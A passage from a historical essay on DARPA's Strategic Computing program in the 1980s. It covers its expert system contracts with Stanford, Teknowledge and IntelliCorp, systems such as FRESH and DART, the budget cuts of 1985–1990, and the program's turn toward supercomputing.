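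Lederberg wrote that the disagreement was mainly about how soon the applications would arrive. This understates Everett's point, which would apply even if they all arrived on time. DARPA had partly answered Brooks in the 1983 plan, where it promised to choose applications that were "aggressive but feasible", test the technology at a realistic scale, and replace applications if better ones came along. Those promises were sensible, but they didn't resolve Brooks's doubt that the applications were feasible at all. In any case, the study appeared a year after Congress had funded the program.

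Some computer scientists worried that the usual few universities would get most of the money. Cooper replied that researchers would have to compete for it. In the plan, however, DARPA made an exception for the most advanced AI ideas, where it would consult "leading participants in the field" and choose the recipients itself.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions among researchers at Xerox in 1981, objected to the program's purpose. Its members argued that because military applications drove the whole program, even someone working on chip design or theories of thought would be helping to build machines that killed without human control. They expected the land vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked who would program it to recognize friendly troops or children. They also thought AI was too unreliable to trust with weapons, especially nuclear ones.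 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defense program, in March 1983, and many critics suspected that the two programs were really one.

The plan gave them some grounds for concern. DARPA listed "weapons delivery" among the possible missions of autonomous land vehicles, and expected missile defense to rely almost completely on automated systems. But the vehicle it proposed was for reconnaissance, the pilot's associate was to assist the pilot rather than replace him, and the naval commander would choose among the options himself.

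Cooper did little to reassure the critics. When senators asked him whether a president would have time to make a decision before a missile defense system fired, he dismissed the question as hypothetical, and Joseph Biden told him he didn't want the program in the hands of "a man like you". Cooper privately doubted that missile defense would work and was glad to move DARPA's share of it to a separate office. Roland and Shiman add that the group's opposition helped Strategic Computing in the Pentagon, where officers also saw fighting machines in the plan but liked the idea.

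## What did the expert system contracts produce, and why was the money cut back?

On February 21, 1984, Ronald Ohlander, the naval officer who managed DARPA's AI programs, advertised for organizations that could do research on expert systems. He received fifty proposals, had a panel of DARPA colleagues and outside specialists review them, and recommended six. Five dealt with problems common to many expert systems. Stanford would work on computer architectures, Bolt, Beranek and Newman on getting knowledge out of experts, Ohio State University on programs that explain their conclusions, and the University of Massachusetts and General Electric on reasoning under uncertainty. The sixth came from Teknowledge, a company near Stanford that wanted to build a general-purpose tool for making expert systems. Lynn Conway, who had rewritten the program's plan the year before, insisted on another tool-building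 project, and Ohlander chose IntelliCorp, a nearby company.

Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford project and had helped start both companies, so he was connected to three of the seven contracts. Roland and Shiman say the two companies made the best proposals DARPA received for the general tool. That is plausible, since Feigenbaum's group had been making shells since the mid-1970s, but it also suggests that DARPA had few people to turn to.

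### Stanford's parallel machines

Feigenbaum's laboratory turned to machines with many processors to reach the 12,000 rules a second that DARPA wanted, and called this work the Advanced Architectures Project. DARPA's contract ran from March 1985 to March 1990, and NASA, Boeing and Digital Equipment Corporation also supported some of the work. In their final report, *Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures*, Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1991) count more than fifty technical papers.

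The group adapted the blackboard design of its sonar program, HASP, to parallel computers in two frameworks, Cage and Poligon. *The ELINT Application on Poligon* (Rice, 1989) describes experiments on Poligon's performance with an electronic intelligence program. Another test program tracked aircraft by radar.

Extra processors only help if they all have work to do. In a machine with thousands of them, no processor can find out quickly how busy the rest are, so it can't tell whether to hand work over or take more on. Max Hailperin, in one of the papers that Feigenbaum and colleagues reprint, proposed that each processor should predict the total load from older information. He measured the tasks waiting in the aircraft program at ten intervals in each radar scan and found that the load roughly repeated itself from scan to scan. If *z(t)* is the load at interval *t*, the core of his model is

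*z(t) ≈ z(t−1) + [z(t−10) − z(t−11)]*

The model estimates the current load by adding the change at the same point in the previous scan to the load a moment ago. It also corrects for its own recent errors. In the version that best fitted the data, the load one scan earlier had more weight than the load a moment earlier, because aircraft change more slowly than the tasks inside a computer. Forecasts that used only information at least one scan old were "usually moderately accurate".

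This finding was useful for a machine whose processors receive information about each other after a delay. But Hailperin had shown that the load was predictable only in the simplest stage of the aircraft program. He expected later stages, such as guessing what a pilot intended, to react mainly to sudden changes, which would make the load harder to predict. His measurements also don't establish how much faster an expert system would run if its load could be predicted.

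### Two attempts at a universal tool

Feigenbaum had started Teknowledge with nineteen other computer scientists, mostly from Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, who each put in a few thousand dollars. Frederick Hayes-Roth, its chief scientist, had joined full time after the RAND Corporation fired him for giving the army a Teknowledge seminar on expert systems. DARPA first budgeted $1,813,260 over two years for Teknowledge to develop ABE, which was supposed to let builders connect different kinds of reasoning, existing programs and several programming languages in one expert system.

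IntelliCorp began in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to Stanford's program for planning genetics experiments. It gave Feigenbaum stock and a seat on its board. When sales were poor in 1983, he suggested turning the shell EMYCIN into a general product, and the company released KEE, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, late that year. He also recommended that the company apply to DARPA. By then he had left the boards of both companies because they had become competitors, but he still consulted for both. He returned to IntelliCorp as chairman in 1988.

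IntelliCorp's first contract, for $1,286,781, was to develop KEE into a much larger tool that would compare hypothetical situations, plan, fall back on default assumptions, run a blackboard and explain its results. It would also do "truth maintenance", keeping track of the assumptions behind each conclusion so that the program can withdraw the conclusion if an assumption fails. Researchers had worked on all of these abilities before, but no one had tried to combine them in one piece of software. Combining them is harder than building them separately because, for instance, truth maintenance has to keep track of conclusions from every other part of the tool.

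Both companies made enough progress for DARPA to renew their contracts in 1986. J. Allen Sears, who had taken over the expert systems work, asked for $5.4 million to continue ABE for another two years. Teknowledge finished a first prototype in 1987, but ABE never combined all the promised abilities in a single system, and the company couldn't sell it. Part of the trouble was that Teknowledge had written ABE in Lisp, which AI researchers preferred, while General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted expert systems in the more widely used C. DARPA's second contract didn't cover converting ABE to C, although Robert Kahn had promised in his draft plan of May 1983 to support the language.

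IntelliCorp produced a prototype called OPUS and put parts of it into KEE, including truth maintenance and the comparison of hypothetical situations. Richard Fikes, who led the work, left for Stanford in October 1987 in search of steadier funding. According to Roland and Shiman, his colleagues then worked on their separate pieces and nobody made them fit together. Conrad Bock, one of those colleagues, didn't remember any loss of focus. Both companies went back to writing custom systems for individual clients.

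Roland and Shiman say in one place that Teknowledge couldn't make a version of ABE that worked on Strategic Computing's applications. Elsewhere they say that the applications contractors did use ABE and KEE, and that one team used ABE to model and assemble the pilot's associate. DARPA paperwork from September 1989 also cites that use as a partial validation of ABE. The companies evidently made tools that helped skilled programmers, but they failed to make the *generic expert system*, Roland and Shiman's name for software that could serve many fields once someone had loaded the knowledge.

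### Programs with one job

The navy had more success with FRESH, an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. FRESH monitored the readiness of ships and helped the staff decide which to assign to each task. Its developers started work in 1984 and installed a first prototype in June 1986. By 1987 an improved version took ninety minutes to do what usually took the staff fifteen hours.

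That tenfold saving comes from DARPA's own reports and plans, and it measures only time, so FRESH's advice could have been worse even though it came sooner. The navy's actions are better evidence that FRESH was useful, because the navy used it routinely and later made the program that included it an integral part of a larger command system.

FRESH's builders had several advantages over Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. They knew which decisions the program had to support, could ask the people who made those decisions, and could improve each prototype after the staff had tried it. They could also leave out reasoning that the job didn't need. The makers of a universal tool have to guess what strangers will need, and each guess adds another part that must work with the rest. Saul Amarel, who directed DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, considered a generic expert system a contradiction in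 terms, since an expert must be an expert in something.

A narrow task didn't guarantee success. Carnegie Mellon wrote an expert system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, but its researchers had no security clearances, so they had to develop it with false data and couldn't see the knowledge the navy had put in. The navy found the system promising, though it couldn't keep up with events in real time. Lockheed's version of the pilot's associate did very well in a demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the air force to turn it into a finished product that ran on existing computers. Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, said the displays in the final 1992 version were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". FRESH had an easier job because a fleet's staff can wait ninety minutes for results, much longer than a fighter pilot can.

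DART, a later planning program that DARPA funded under Strategic Computing, also worked at the pace of a military staff. It used expert systems to plan which ships and aircraft should carry a military force, how to load them and what routes they should take. The military used it in 1990 to plan VII Corps' move from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's value in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they don't say who made the claim or give a calculation to support it.

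### The cuts of 1985 and 1986

Amarel, a computer scientist from Rutgers University, came to DARPA in August 1985 after being promised more money. The acting director, James Tegnalia, was more interested in weapons than computers and was holding some of that money back. Congress then cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million. In December President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. He exempted military pay and missile defense, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share of the cuts.

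DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million, and 62 percent of that came from the two computing offices that Amarel merged into the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) in 1986. DARPA's leaders had chosen to protect other work. In 1987 they spent about $40 million on a program for armor and anti-armor weapons and $100 million on the National Aerospace Plane, which was meant to reach the stratosphere and perhaps orbit.

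| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 for Strategic Computing | Spent or available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | about $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Over these four years the program received about three-quarters of its planned funding. Some of the early shortfall was a transfer rather than a cut, because DARPA had moved its gallium arsenide chip research to the missile defense office. The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University. The 1988 figure was the program's peak, although DARPA's annual report put that year's allocation at only $115 million.

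These cuts did much less damage to AI than to other parts of Strategic Computing. In 1986 the program's AI budget fell 8 percent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while its budget for new computer architectures fell 38 percent. The AI budget then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. The AI managers spread the losses across their projects. Carnegie Mellon, for example, bought one experimental vehicle instead of five, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp still got their renewals. The cuts slowed the program, but they don't explain why DARPA later turned away from expert systems.

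### Schwartz and the case against expert systems

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, succeeded Amarel in September 1987. He had just argued in an encyclopedia article that AI had found no general principles by which a machine could organize its own knowledge. He thought expert systems worked because their makers had narrowed the problem and then done some "clever specialized programming". If so, programmers could reuse little of their work from one field in the next, and they had no basis for building a generic expert system. Schwartz thought that AI researchers might have to build many separate systems for particular kinds of reasoning.

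He thought more money wouldn't produce the ideas AI was missing, though he didn't think AI was impossible. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, and said DARPA should behave like a surfer and wait for a promising wave instead of swimming against the current.

On his first trip to the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and had each project leader stand at the other end and justify the project in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". Schwartz let the two companies' contracts continue, but told them they wouldn't get full funding to finish the work or any extension. They had to deliver any results by the end of fiscal 1990.

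Robert Simpson, one of the AI program managers, responded with a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or in prototype. The list was a good argument that AI was useful, but it didn't address Schwartz's question of whether the systems had anything in common. FRESH fits both views, because it was useful and built for one job. Schwartz's position was weakest on what to do next, since his own argument could justify paying for more programs like FRESH. He did some of this, supporting a battle-planning system that the army liked while canceling the autonomous land vehicle.

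His budgets show a substantial cut to AI:

- ISTO's combined spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a drop of at least a third.
- Its basic AI program, which was separate from Strategic Computing, fell by $13 million in one year to $21.8 million.
- Expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988 under Amarel's budgets, then fell to $3 million in 1990, a drop of 42 percent.

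Roland and Shiman took most of these numbers from internal program reviews and warn that they are projections, so actual spending may have differed. Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle, and started new work on neural networks and machine learning, so the common account that he gutted AI is too simple. Some of the pressure for cuts came from his superior Craig Fields, then a deputy director of DARPA. In expert systems, much of the reduction may have come from funding for the two companies. If DARPA paid ABE's $5.4 million evenly over two years from the expert systems budget, ABE alone took about half of that budget in 1988.

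Stanford seems to have done better. Its architectures contract ran until March 1990, six months after Schwartz had left DARPA, and Feigenbaum thought that Schwartz had treated him fairly. The contract's subject may have helped, because parallel computing was the wave that Schwartz wanted to ride. (He had worked on a parallel computer at New York University and had applied for Strategic Computing money for it, so he wasn't a neutral judge either.)

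The cuts didn't last long. Fields agreed to restore much of the basic AI funding for 1991, and Barry Boehm, who took over ISTO in November 1989, restored what Schwartz had cut. Boehm had been skeptical of AI himself, but he changed his mind, partly because Feigenbaum, John McCarthy and other leaders of the field came to tell him that the field depended on DARPA.

### The turn to supercomputers

The restored money went to a program whose purpose had changed. Stephen Squires, who ran the architectures work, had wanted parallel computers partly so that AI programs would run faster. By 1987 he saw that the new machines were also very good at ordinary numerical calculation, and he began planning for one that could do a trillion operations a second. Scientists wanted such machines for problems like forecasting the weather and designing drugs, most of which didn't involve expert systems.

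Squires's 1989 plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing reflected the change. It no longer gave machine intelligence its own level and made it part of "software" instead. DARPA never released the plan. In 1991 it split ISTO into one office for software and intelligent systems, under Boehm, and another for computer systems, under Squires.

High-performance computing probably drew more attention than money away from expert systems. The expert systems budget was about $5 million at its height, too little to pay for much of what Squires had in mind, and most of the growth in high-performance computing came from new appropriations. For fiscal 1992 the White House asked for $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. The High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991. DARPA had a popular new program to describe to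 Congress and little reason to bring up Strategic Computing. It had published no annual report on Strategic Computing since 1988, and Fields, by then DARPA's director, didn't mention the program in his budget testimony of March 1990.

Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993. DARPA never formally explained the results to Congress. Roland later requested the accounts under the Freedom of Information Act, and they totaled $1,000,417,775.68, almost exactly the planned $1 billion.
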